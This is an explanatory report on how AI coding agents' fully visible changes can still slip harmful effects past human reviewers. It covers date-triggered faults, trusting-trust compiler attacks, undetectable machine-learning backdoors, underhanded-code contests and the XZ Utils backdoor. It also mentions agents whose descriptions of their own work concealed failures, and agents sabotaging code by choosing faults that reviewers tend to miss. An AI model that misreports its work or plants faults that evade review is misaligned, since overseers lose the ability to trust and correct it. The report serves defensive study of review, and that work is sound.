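# Harmful effects hidden in AI agents' changes that reviewers saw and approved

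## What a reviewed change shows and what it can leave unseen

An AI coding agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out software work over many steps. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and returns a result. Many organisations have someone check this work before it reaches users, which programmers call code review. The practice is decades older than AI agents and is based on the idea that a second person who sees every altered line can stop a bad change before it does damage. Sometimes a reviewer sees every altered line and approves a change that still does damage. The causes range from a typo to a backdoor, which is a behaviour deliberately planted to give someone unauthorised access or control.

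This report covers harmful changes that were completely recorded. An agent that deletes a file and leaves the deletion out of its report poses a different problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists silent edits and deletions among the risks of agents, and better records would do much to reduce those risks.

### How an agent's work reaches users

Programmers keep a project in a version control system, most commonly Git, which stores earlier versions of the project's files. The agent works on a copy. When it finishes a piece of work, it records a commit, a saved set of changes with a short message. The system can compare any two commits and produce a diff, a list of the lines added and removed between them. Diffs usually show removed lines in red and added lines in green, with a few unchanged lines around them for context.

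The agent then opens a pull request, which submits a proposed set of changes and a written description for review before anyone merges the changes into the project. The version control system computes the diff, so the diff includes every edited line in a tracked file. But the agent writes the description, which can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures.

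Much of what an agent does never touches a tracked file. It may alter a database, a server's settings or the permissions of an account. A change manifest, a list of everything the agent altered, supplied with its work, can cover these too. How far to trust the manifest depends on who compiled it, the agent itself or a separate system that logged the agent's actions. An organisation can also require a staged commit, which the agent prepares and records but which takes effect only after someone approves it. (Git's own "staging area" is something else: it holds the edits that a developer has picked for the next commit.)

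Automated tests usually run on the pull request while the reviewer reads the diff, asks for corrections and eventually approves it. A person or an automatic rule then merges the change into the project's main version. Deployment, which installs that version on the machines that serve users, may follow within minutes or after weeks. So the reviewer judges the text of a change before it has any effect, and usually on a different machine from the one where the effect will appear.

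### Disclosure, legibility and oversight

Suppose a public library's website sends borrowers a reminder three days before a book is due. The librarian asks an agent to send it on the due date instead. The agent edits one line of a settings file, changing the number of days from 3 to 0. The diff shows the old line and the new one, and the description reads "Send reminders on the due date". The reviewer sees that the diff matches the description and approves the change. From the next morning, nobody gets a reminder, because the code that reads the setting treats 0 as "reminders off". That code is in a file the agent didn't edit, so it wasn't in the diff.

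Disclosure means making the change itself available to the person responsible, whether or not that person understands it. Legibility is how well a given reviewer, with the time and tools at hand, can predict a change's effects from what is shown. In the library case, disclosure was complete but legibility was poor, since the reviewer predicted the wrong effect. The same two-line diff could have been more legible with a different reviewer, more time or better tools. A colleague who had written the reminder program would have spotted the trouble at a glance. With ten more minutes, the original reviewer might have opened the other file, and a tool that listed tomorrow's outgoing mail would have shown an empty list.

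Oversight requires still more. The reviewer must understand a change well enough to judge it and have the power to stop or reverse it. The library's reviewer had that power but didn't understand the change well enough. The knowledgeable colleague might read the diff and see what the 0 will do, but if the website merges agents' changes automatically after an hour and she has no right to undo them, she isn't overseeing the change either.

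Researchers draw similar distinctions. Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. In their summary, the European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight, which includes the ability to interpret a system's outputs and to reverse or override them. This covers both understanding and power. They add that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) adopts the term "epistemic access" from earlier work for what people need beyond a place in the process. Legibility is roughly that access, measured for one change and one reader. People disagree about whether an organisation may still count the reminder change as overseen, given that someone approved it with everything in view.

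### Four ways a fully shown change can be illegible

The four categories below organize the evidence but are not an established taxonomy, and some changes fit more than one.

The fault may be in the changed lines but easy to miss. Suppose the agent rewrites the library's reminder program, and one comparison in a 400-line diff selects books due "after today" when the task called for "today or later". Borrowers whose books are due today get no reminder. The reviewer can see everything needed to catch the error and lacks only attention, time or skill. More of any of these helps, and so does a specification, a statement of what the software is supposed to do, because the reviewer can check the comparison against it. When such a fault is deliberate, it is called underhanded code, which is source code written to look correct to a reader while doing something harmful.

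In other changes the effect depends on code, data or settings outside the diff, as with the library's 0, where a reviewer could not have found the problem from the two changed lines alone. The reviewer has to know that another file matters and which one, and a large system can have thousands of candidates. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on how it uses its Claude models in its own engineering, gives an example of such a dependency. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of a single obscure debugging flag in the environment where the jobs ran. Claude found the flag by testing one setting at a time, and in about two hours did what Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days. Anthropic does not say whether anyone had reviewed the upgrade, so the episode is not evidence about reviewers. It does give an idea of how long the search can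 take even when engineers know that something is wrong.

Some effects appear only under a condition that was absent at review. This condition, called a trigger, can be a date, an input or a setting. Suppose the library's new program calculates the days left on a loan by subtracting today's day of the month from the due day. On the 10th, for a book due on the 13th, it gets 3, which is right. On the 30th, for a book due on the 2nd, it gets minus 28, and no reminder goes out. A careful reviewer could find this fault by reading the code, but one who doubts their own reading will probably run the program, and on the 10th it works correctly. Passing tests show how software behaves under the conditions the tests create, though some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took test results as guarantees of correct code. In a staged rollout, a team releases a change to a small share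 of machines or users and watches the results before going further. This helps only if the trigger occurs while someone is watching. A two-week trial of the reminder program starting on the 5th would end before the fault appeared.

Finally, the artifact may be unreadable to humans. If an agent replaces a compiled program (a binary), an ordinary diff tool shows only that the file differs. If the source code exists, the reviewer can read it and check the binary's provenance, the verifiable record of where the binary came from and what it was built from. But the weights of a machine-learning model, the numbers (often billions) that training has adjusted, have no human-readable source from which a reviewer could work out what the model will do.

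Large datasets are hard to review even when each row is plain English. At one row a second, ten million rows take about 2,800 hours to read, well over a working year, and a reader who finished would still not know what a model will learn from them. Agents already work on such data. Anthropic uses Claude to generate and process training data, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, a report on the company's filing for a stock-market listing.

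### Why a mistake and an act of sabotage can look the same

The agent that changed 3 to 0 may have reasonably assumed that zero days before the due date means the due date. Or it may have known what 0 does and wanted the reminders off. The diff is identical in both cases, and the description doesn't help distinguish them, since a saboteur would write the same innocent sentence. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the change, such as from the instructions the agent received or a pattern across many changes. The agent's logged reasoning may also help, but it is weak evidence because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

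Sabotage could start with the person directing the agent, who could ask for the harmful change. An outsider could also steer the agent by planting text in material it reads, an attack known as prompt injection, which Dhanorkar and colleagues list among the security risks of coding agents. Or the agent could pursue a goal that nobody gave it. The reviewer sees the same diff in all three cases.

Sabotage is worth distinguishing from honest mistakes, even though the borrowers miss their reminders either way, mainly because a saboteur can choose flaws that reviewers are likely to miss. Honest mistakes occur regardless of what reviewers are good at catching.

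Review can catch most honest mistakes and still miss most sabotage. Let *d(k)* be the probability that review catches a fault of kind *k*, and let *p(k)* be the share of honest mistakes that are of that kind. The share of honest mistakes that review catches is the average of *d(k)* weighted by *p(k)*, or the sum of *p(k)* × *d(k)* over all kinds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of mistakes are of a kind reviewers catch 95% of the time, and the other 10% are of a kind they catch 10% of the time. Review then catches 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865, or 86.5% of honest mistakes. A saboteur who knows which faults the reviewers tend to miss picks the kind with the lowest *d(k)* among those that would do the desired harm. If the second kind would do that harm, the same reviewers catch the sabotage only 10% of the time.

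The argument assumes that the saboteur knows what the reviewers tend to miss. A saboteur who guesses wrongly will be caught more often, and one who wants a particular harm may find that only easily caught faults produce it. The 10% catch rate is therefore the reviewers' worst case in this example, and they could catch a real attacker much more often. Still, a catch rate measured on accidents is weak evidence of protection against sabotage. A report of an accidental outage can prove that an approved change was illegible, but it doesn't show how often a deliberately harmful change would get through.

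What a team does after finding a fault also depends on whether the fault was deliberate. If it was an honest mistake, the team repairs the line and perhaps adds a test, but if it was sabotage, the team has to suspect every other change from the same source, including those that reviewers readily approved.

### How much of the code AI now writes

Even without AI, reviewers approved harmful changes by human programmers for decades, but agents now write much more of the code. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to listing documents covered by Business Standard. At Google, 75% of new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to its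 chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*. He had put the share at more than a quarter in October 2024, on an earnings call that Fortune (2024) covered.

Companies that sell AI coding tools reported these figures themselves, and the figures do not measure the same thing. Anthropic's figure for May counts lines merged to production that its records can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls this conservative, because the records have gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no human typed either. Pichai gives no method. On the 90% figure, Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution or say how much of the generated code reaches production without human editing. It adds that Anthropic itself warns that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics.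 An outside study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026), found a far lower share, though for different code. It attributed to AI about 29% of the Python functions it examined from the United States on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site.

For review, the volume of code may matter more than the share written by AI. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. If they had the same hours for reading, each line would get an eighth of the time. Legibility depends on the time available, so it would fall even if the code were as clear as before. Engineers who no longer type code can spend more hours reading it, which offsets some of this, but not all of it at Anthropic, which calls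 human code review a new bottleneck.

A rising share of AI-written code does not by itself mean worse code. Many of Anthropic's staff judge Claude's code to be roughly as good as human code, though not all agree. But the people who approve AI-written code are often unsure of it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey in which only 26% of engineers and engineering leaders were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey.

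## What theory says inspection and testing can establish

More time and better tools would remove much, but not all, of reviewers' uncertainty about AI-written changes. Mathematicians have proved limits that hold for any reviewer, human or machine. Computer scientists have found ways to avoid several of these limits, usually by requiring more from whoever submits the change.

### Why no procedure can judge every program

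In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that nobody can build a tool that reads any program and correctly reports whether it would ever do harm. Such a tool would make most review unnecessary. Rice's theorem covers every yes-or-no question about what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever deletes a library's loan records. Unless the answer is the same for every program, no procedure can answer the question correctly for all of them. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. A tool can easily check whether a program contains the word "delete", but the word may appear only in an error message.

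The proof builds on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of programs that delete loan records. To learn whether some program A finishes, they could write a new program that first runs A in a simulation, where it can't affect anything real, and then deletes the loan records. The new program deletes the records if and only if A finishes. They could therefore use the detector to find out whether any given program finishes, which Turing showed is impossible. The same argument works for any other harm.

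Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could follow a program through every state the machine can be in. Engineers do this for small designs, using a method called model checking. But a single kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8192 different states, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so most software has far too many states to check this way.

Rice's theorem matters less to code review than it may seem, because a project can reject any change whose effects its reviewers or tools can't work out. Many programming languages have a type checker that refuses a program unless it can confirm that the program never, for example, multiplies a number by a name. The checker also refuses some programs that would have run correctly, and programmers put up with this because rewriting them is usually easy. A project could add its own rules, such as banning code that assembles and runs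 new code on the fly, or blocking the library's reminder program from opening network connections other than the one to the mail server. Asking for a simpler version of a confusing change is also easier when an agent wrote it than when a colleague did.

A rule to reject any change the reviewer can't follow works only if reviewers notice when they have failed to understand something. It doesn't stop a change that looks clear but isn't. The reviewer who approved the library's change from 3 to 0 didn't notice any confusion. A ban on network connections doesn't depend on the reviewer's attention, provided that a tool enforces it. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) points out a related weakness in automatic scanners. They mostly look for errors that programmers often make by accident, and an attacker can run the same scanner beforehand to see what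 it flags.

### What passing tests show about a hidden trigger

A reviewer who can't settle a question by reading can run the program. Suppose that a harmful behaviour appears only when an input meets some trigger, and that a random test meets the trigger with probability *p*. One test misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one test exposes the behaviour is

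1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the trigger is one particular value of a 32-bit number, *p* is 1/2^32, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A million random tests then have about a 0.02% chance of finding it. About 3 billion tests would give a 50% chance, and 13 billion a 95% chance. At a thousand tests a second, 3 billion take about five weeks, which a determined team could manage. If the trigger is one value of a 64-bit number, reaching a 50% chance at the same rate would take about 400 million years.

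By the same formula, if more than about three in a million inputs were harmful, a million random tests would miss them all less than 5% of the time. So after a million clean tests, a tester can be fairly confident that harmful inputs are rarer than that. This may be good enough for honest mistakes, since a fault that almost never appears often does little damage. But it offers little protection against sabotage, because whoever planted the trigger knows it and can supply it on the first attempt.

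If the trigger is a future date, tests run under today's date can never meet it, so *p* and the chance of detection are both zero, however many tests anyone runs. Wheeler describes a real case in which a disgruntled system administrator left a few lines of date-triggered code at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber. On 4 March 2002, after he had resigned, the code began deleting files on more than 1,000 of the firm's 1,500 networked computers. Assessing and repairing the damage cost the firm more than $3 million.

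Testers can set the clock ahead to look for delayed effects. Developers of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system based on Linux, have an automatic service that builds each software package twice under different conditions, with the clock set 18 months ahead for the second build. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) reports that this exposed packages that would have stopped building once a security certificate inside them expired. The service varies more than 30 conditions, but it can only vary those that somebody thought of, and a clock set 18 months ahead won't reveal an effect due in three years.

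Reviewers can also use coverage tools to choose tests, rather than relying on random inputs. These tools record which lines of a program the tests have run, so if a line that deletes files has never run, the reviewer can look for the condition that would make it run. Combining reading and testing in this way is much more effective than running a million random tests, at least when the harmful behaviour has its own lines of code. A staged rollout, like random testing, can miss a rare trigger.

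### Whether the reviewed source is the program that runs

Even a reviewer who reads a diff perfectly may not be examining what the computer runs. The diff shows changes to source code, which another program, the compiler, usually translates into the binary that the computer runs.

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a compiler he had altered to insert a backdoor when it compiled the Unix login program. The source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean, because the alteration survived only in the compiler's binary. A reviewer could have read every line without finding anything wrong. Recompiling everything from source wouldn't have helped either, since the altered compiler would have inserted the alteration into the new compiler. According to Wheeler, Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, and the group never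 noticed. Thompson later gave assurances that the altered compiler never left the company.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have used any other program that handles programs, or even the hardware's microcode. A useful way to read his conclusion is that source review establishes something about the running program only if somebody can show that the two correspond. Read literally, it would rule out trusting almost all software, including the compiler that a very cautious person would use to build their own.

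Attackers have exploited the gap between source code and compiled binaries. Wheeler mentions a virus discovered in 2009 that modified installed Delphi compilers so that they infected every program they produced. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's Orion software while it was being built. Lamb and Zacchiroli note that this led to a severe data breach across several US government agencies. The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, also depended on the step from source to binary.

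Reproducible builds are one way to check that a binary came from its stated source. Lamb and Zacchiroli call a build reproducible if the same versions of the source, tools and libraries always produce bit-for-bit identical files on any machine. Independent builders can then compile the source and publish checksums, which are short codes computed from the resulting files. A user who downloads the supplier's binary can compare its checksum with theirs. If the supplier's machine inserted something during the build, the checksums won't match.

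Making builds identical takes a surprising amount of work. Many programs record the date they were compiled, which is enough to make two honest builds differ, and others record the folder they were built in. When Lamb and Zacchiroli wrote, developers had spent seven years on Debian and could reproduce more than 95% of the 30,000-odd packages in its development branch. By May 2026, the share for its next release was over 98%, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. That month, Debian began to block new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible (*bits from the release team*, 2026). The release team allows exceptions, as Gevers clarified in *Re: bits from the release team* (2026).

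Reproducibility protects users only if someone repeats the build and users act on a mismatch. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) says that very few independent verifiers exist, although much important software is already reproducible. The method also assumes that the builders do not all share the same fault. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) notes that if all of them use one compromised compiler, they can produce matching malicious binaries. Comparing checksums cannot detect this attack, which is the same as Thompson's case.

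Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, which brings in a second compiler of different origin. In the common case of a compiler that was built from its own source code, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second, trusted compiler. The output differs from the suspect binary, because the two compilers translate code differently. But it should behave as the source prescribes.
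2. The tester uses that output to compile the same source again. This time the translation follows the rules in the suspect compiler's own source, so the result should be identical to the suspect binary.
3. The tester compares the two files bit for bit. If they match, the suspect binary corresponds to its source. If the binary contained a hidden addition like Thompson's, they would differ.

An innocent difference, such as a recorded date, would also make the comparison fail, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack. A match proves correspondence only if the trusted compiler contains nothing that would affect this particular compilation and interprets the source as the source requires. The suspect compiler must also be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input, and the tester must be able to trust the machine and the comparison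 tool.

These assumptions are much easier to meet than Thompson's demand that you write everything yourself. The trusted compiler can be slow and lack most features, as long as it can compile this one source. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, plus any other compiler used to repeat the test. Wheeler gives a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a deliberately corrupted compiler, which the method exposed.

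Neither method checks the source for harm. Wheeler says somebody still has to review the source, though this is typically far easier than reviewing a binary. If an agent's pull request contains a binary, it makes sense to require the source and a build that others can repeat, but the reviewer still faces the difficulty of reading code.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Model weights have no readable source to check, and a result from cryptography sets a stricter limit for them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. In the paper's example, the customer is a bank that wants to know which loan applications to approve. A dishonest trainer could return a classifier as accurate as an honestly trained one and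 keep a secret key. Anyone with the key could then get the answer they want by making a tiny change to any application.

The paper proves two main results, which correspond roughly to testing a program and reading it. In the first, the inspector can submit inputs and see the outputs but cannot look inside the model. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), a trainer can plant a backdoor, for every training procedure, that no efficient inspector of this kind can detect. Such an inspector could not find an input on which the honest and backdoored versions differ, even if allowed to query both.

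In the second result, the inspector sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The theorem covers certain simple neural networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, a problem also used as the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. These assumptions are unproven, but much of modern cryptography relies on similar ones.

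"Undetectable" here has a technical meaning: no efficient procedure can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An inspector with unlimited computing time might still succeed, but the inspection could take longer than the age of the universe.

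The paper says in summary that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is true in the worst case, against a trainer who uses the best known methods. It doesn't mean that any model now in use has such a backdoor, or that every backdoor is hard to find. The second result also doesn't automatically extend to large language models, whose trainers adjust all the weights over many rounds. The paper calls its construction for simple networks a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

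Whether a defender can detect a backdoor also depends on how it got into the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies backdoors that enter only through the labels on corrupted training examples, the kind most studied in language models. For such an attack to work, the model has to learn to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this.

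The defender needs those examples, however, and may have none until someone uses the backdoor. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights, and it concerns recovering the trigger rather than discovering that a backdoor exists. It therefore limits where the 2022 result applies but doesn't give inspectors a general test.

A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs. One of its examples is an addition program that gives wrong answers on some inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the defender picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results. The random number cancels out, and the program never receives *x* and *y* together.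 If the defender repeats this several times with different random numbers, the most common answer is very likely to be correct.

This works because the structure of addition lets someone split one question into random ones. The paper proves similar results for models whose correct answers come close to a linear or polynomial function, and for some other models. It is unknown whether a coding agent's decisions have any usable structure of this kind, and the paper describes its results as preliminary evidence for real-world models.

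Checking a model's provenance is of more immediate help, because comparing two weight files shows whether they differ, even if nobody can tell what the difference does. Microsoft researchers reported in 2026 that reliably detecting edited weights requires the original weights for comparison, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. But if a dishonest trainer put a backdoor in the original, neither a match nor a perfect custody record will reveal it.

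### Proof in place of reading

For ordinary code, formal verification is the strongest answer to these limits. A programmer or agent writes a specification in a precise mathematical language and supplies a proof that the code satisfies it. A program called a verifier then checks the proof. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the verifier only has to check the proof it is given, and can reject any code without a valid one. It doesn't have to work out what arbitrary programs do.

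A proof also covers every input that the specification allows, including the one value in 2^64 that tests would never reach. For the reminder program that miscounts the days at the end of a month, the specification could require it to send a reminder, for every loan and every date, if and only if the book is due exactly three days later. No proof exists that the faulty program meets this specification, and the reviewer would not need to think of month ends, or wait for one, to find that out.

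The proof covers only the source code, so the steps that turn source into binary still need protection. Wheeler describes one remedy, the CompCert compiler, whose developers have proved that its output preserves the meaning of the source. The proof also relies on assumptions about the program's environment, for example that a mail server delivers what the program hands to it. And a proof needs a precise claim, which is hard to state for a language model's weights, because a property like "never writes harmful code" is not a mathematical statement.

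The main objection to proving code correct used to be the time it took, since experts often needed far longer to write a proof than to write the code. AI systems have weakened that objection. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) tested whether language models could produce code together with a proof that it met a given formal specification. They succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automatic verification, 44.2% in Verus, a tool for the Rust language, and 26.8% in Lean, which is best known for checking mathematical proofs. These differences suggest that success depended heavily on the tools and on how much relevant material the models had seen in training.

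A year later, *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested agents on reported problems in real software projects instead of self-contained exercises. The agents resolved 85.0% of the problems without a ready-made specification, and between 94.0% and 96.2% when given a correct one, depending on the verification tool. Some of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but agents given a correct specification still resolved 6.9 percentage points more on average than agents given only that information. When agents had to write the specification themselves, also requiring them to produce verified code changed the results by at most 1.6 points. *SWE-Proof* concludes that the bottleneck is producing a correct specification.

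When a verifier checks code against a specification, the reviewer still has to judge the specification. This is usually easier than judging the code, and a librarian could probably say whether reminders should go out three days before a book is due. But a specification can be wrong too, and a verifier will accept code that satisfies a wrong one. For example, the rule that every reminder must go to someone whose book is due in three days sounds reasonable, but a program that never sends any reminders satisfies it. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) also warns that code may pass verification against a specification too weak to capture what the user wanted.

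Incomplete specifications are a particular worry where sabotage is possible. A specification can fully describe when a program sends reminders without ruling out that it also copies borrowers' addresses to a stranger. Someone has to prohibit the copying explicitly or limit the program's permissions to prevent it. An overly strict specification tends to get noticed because correct code fails it, but a missing requirement causes no such failure.

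AI-written specifications are often too weak to reject faulty programs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited a set of verified coding tasks in Lean and found that Claude's specifications omitted constraints more often than they got the meaning wrong. It also found errors in the benchmark's own reference specifications, so even the reference answers can't be assumed correct. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives a harmless example of an empty check, that a list's length is at least zero, which is true in correct and faulty programs alike. In its tests of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, 89% of the generated checks were valid code, but the model scored only 26% on completeness, which measures whether the checks reject faulty versions of a program.

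A reviewer could ask for a check of the specification itself, and researchers are trying several kinds. Automatic checks catch errors in its grammar and types, but *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that a well-formed statement can still express the wrong relation. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) turns specifications into checks that a computer can run on concrete examples. A faithful specification should accept valid inputs and correct outputs and reject the rest. For example, a reviewer could test whether it rejects a loan due in three days with no reminder sent. *AfterVibe* (2026) reports that this kind of check caught errors that a language model judge had missed.

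Examples catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to try, so they have the same limits as testing, though milder ones, because errors are easier to spot in a one-sentence specification than in a 400-line diff. An agent that writes both the code and the specification can still misread the task in the same way in both, and the proof will succeed. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) found that verification against a generated specification alone can miss failures that appear when researchers also check whether the specification covers the original requirements. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), the question of when a generated specification faithfully captures the intended problem remains central. For now, a person who knows what the software is for has to read the specification and decide whether it does.

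## Deliberately hidden harm: contests and real attempts

People who deliberately hide faults in code rarely explain how they did it, so most public knowledge of such code comes from contests, where programmers hide faults for fun, and from a few real attempts that failed.

### The Underhanded C Contest

Scott Craver, who teaches computer engineering at Binghamton University, started the Underhanded C Contest, which ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Each year, entrants wrote code for a simple data-processing task. The code had to be "as readable, clear, innocent and straightforward as possible" but secretly do something else, such as miscount votes, skim money from payments or leak information to an eavesdropper. Entrants wrote in C, an old but still widely used language that allows many errors that newer languages prevent.

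The judging criteria for the 2015 Underhanded C Contest included brevity, readability and plausible deniability, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. A very long program can hide a fault by tiring the reader, and a reviewer can reject a muddled one without knowing what is wrong with it. A short, clear program doesn't give the reviewer that reason to reject it. Plausible deniability means that the fault could pass for an honest mistake once found, so the programmer might keep both their job and their access to the code.

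The 2015 round was about verifying nuclear disarmament. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and other catastrophic risks, sponsored it with a $1,000 prize. Under some future treaty, inspectors might use software to confirm that an object is a real warhead before a state gets credit for dismantling it. A state that had tampered with the software could present a fake and keep the real warhead.

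Linus Åkesson won with a program that Craver called "completely innocent, simple, short and readable". Craver said that an adversary could create the conditions in which it misbehaved. The fault came from inconsistent assumptions about the same data in separate files. A reviewer could read either file alone and find nothing wrong, much as the library's reviewer found nothing wrong with changing a 3 to a 0.

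The sponsor worried that there were no agreed standards for writing or reviewing such software. Inspectors did have ways to gain confidence in the hardware, such as picking devices at random or taking them apart.

### How many tricks simple checks would catch

Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, asked whether ordinary programming tools could expose this kind of code. He wrote the study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. He had requested all the entries to Craver's contest but had not received them when he wrote, so he examined 40 programs from the contest that inspired it, the 2004 Obfuscated V Contest. The programs appeared to count votes correctly but didn't, and some went wrong only on Election Day. Two of the 40 were Wheeler's own entries.

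Five weaknesses accounted for 25 of the 40 programs. Nine misused macros, a C feature that replaces one piece of text with another before the program is compiled. Seven relied on characters that look alike. Five read or wrote outside the memory set aside for their data, two contained working code that looked like part of a comment, and two swapped the symbols for setting a value and comparing values. Programmers often make several of these errors by accident, so tools already exist to find them.

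Wheeler then picked five countermeasures:

- the compiler's own warnings, with most of them switched on;
- a tool that detects memory errors while the program runs;
- strict limits on macros;
- a ban on names containing easily confused characters;
- colour highlighting and automatic reformatting, which show where comments really begin and end.

He judged that 30 of the 40 programs would be caught by at least one of the five. The compiler's warning about misleading indentation should have caught one more, but a bug in the warning let it through. He thought six of the other nine would look odd enough to make a reviewer suspicious. Neither the tools nor an initial reading would be likely to stop the remaining three (7.5%), and he suggested further automatic checks for those as well.

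These encouraging numbers probably overstate the protection against a real saboteur. Wheeler chose the countermeasures after seeing the attacks, as he acknowledges. He ran the compiler warnings on every program, but for lack of time he only reasoned about what the memory tool would find. The bigger problem is that the entrants were trying to fool human readers and had no reason to avoid tools that nobody had said would be used. A real attacker can try a project's scanners beforehand, and a coding agent usually runs the project's checks before it submits anything. Wheeler recommends keeping the details of some countermeasures private so that attackers can't work around the whole set.

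His study also gives an idea of how hard these programs are to read, even for people who know they are malicious. The contest's organisers had studied each program closely enough to publish a short explanation of how it cheated, but Wheeler found four of the explanations wrong, misleading or incomplete. For one program, the organisers blamed a pair of similar-looking characters when the main fault was in the arithmetic several lines further on. Another program contained no attack in its published form, and Wheeler left it out of the 40.

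He found the faults easier to spot as he went along, and suggests that training reviewers on such examples might greatly improve their chances of finding them. But he also points out that the organisers had sorted the programs from hardest to easiest, so the faults would have seemed easier to spot even if he hadn't improved.

Tools that catch common mistakes are of little use when the method itself is flawed. Many winners of the Underhanded Crypto Contest, which ran from 2014 to 2018, exploited technical weaknesses in cryptography, and Wheeler concludes that only specialists can review such code properly. Contests can also help later reviewers. The developers of Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, studied the entries to a 2017 contest and changed the language and its compiler to warn about some of the tricks.

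### Why a contest can't give a detection rate

The contests show that a short, readable program can do harm that a competent reader is likely to miss. They don't show how often people plant such code in real projects, because every entrant set out to plant it. They also don't show how often it would pass ordinary review, because the judges knew every entry was malicious and were rating how well the harm was hidden. Measuring how often reviewers catch such code would require giving them a mix of faulty and sound programs without telling them which were which.

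Ordinary review might do better or worse than the contest results suggest. A contest entry is a small, self-contained program, while a real change may depend on thousands of files that the reviewer has never opened. But a real reviewer can run tests and ask who sent the change and why it is needed. Wheeler notes that good tests would have exposed every vote counter in his set that cheated regardless of the date.

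### Linux in 2003 and XZ Utils in 2024

In November 2003, someone tried to plant a backdoor in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. They added two lines that looked like a routine check for invalid options. As Wheeler describes it, the code set a value instead of comparing it, a difference of one character. The change would have given full control of a machine to any program that made one particular, unusual request.

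The attempt was discovered because the intruder had altered only a copy of the source code. The developers kept the official version in one version control system, and a company called BitMover maintained the copy in another for people who preferred it. BitMover checked the copied files after each transfer and found one that didn't match the official version. Developers on the project's mailing list then read the two lines and soon recognised them as a probable backdoor.

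Reading the code worked well once something else had pointed to the right two lines out of several million. It is unknown whether the kernel's reviewers would have noticed those lines in a normal submission, because the intruder bypassed review.

Most Linux systems include the compression package XZ Utils. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had worked on it for more than two years and become one of its maintainers, with the power to approve changes and publish releases. In February and March 2024, the account published two releases containing a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a machine remotely.

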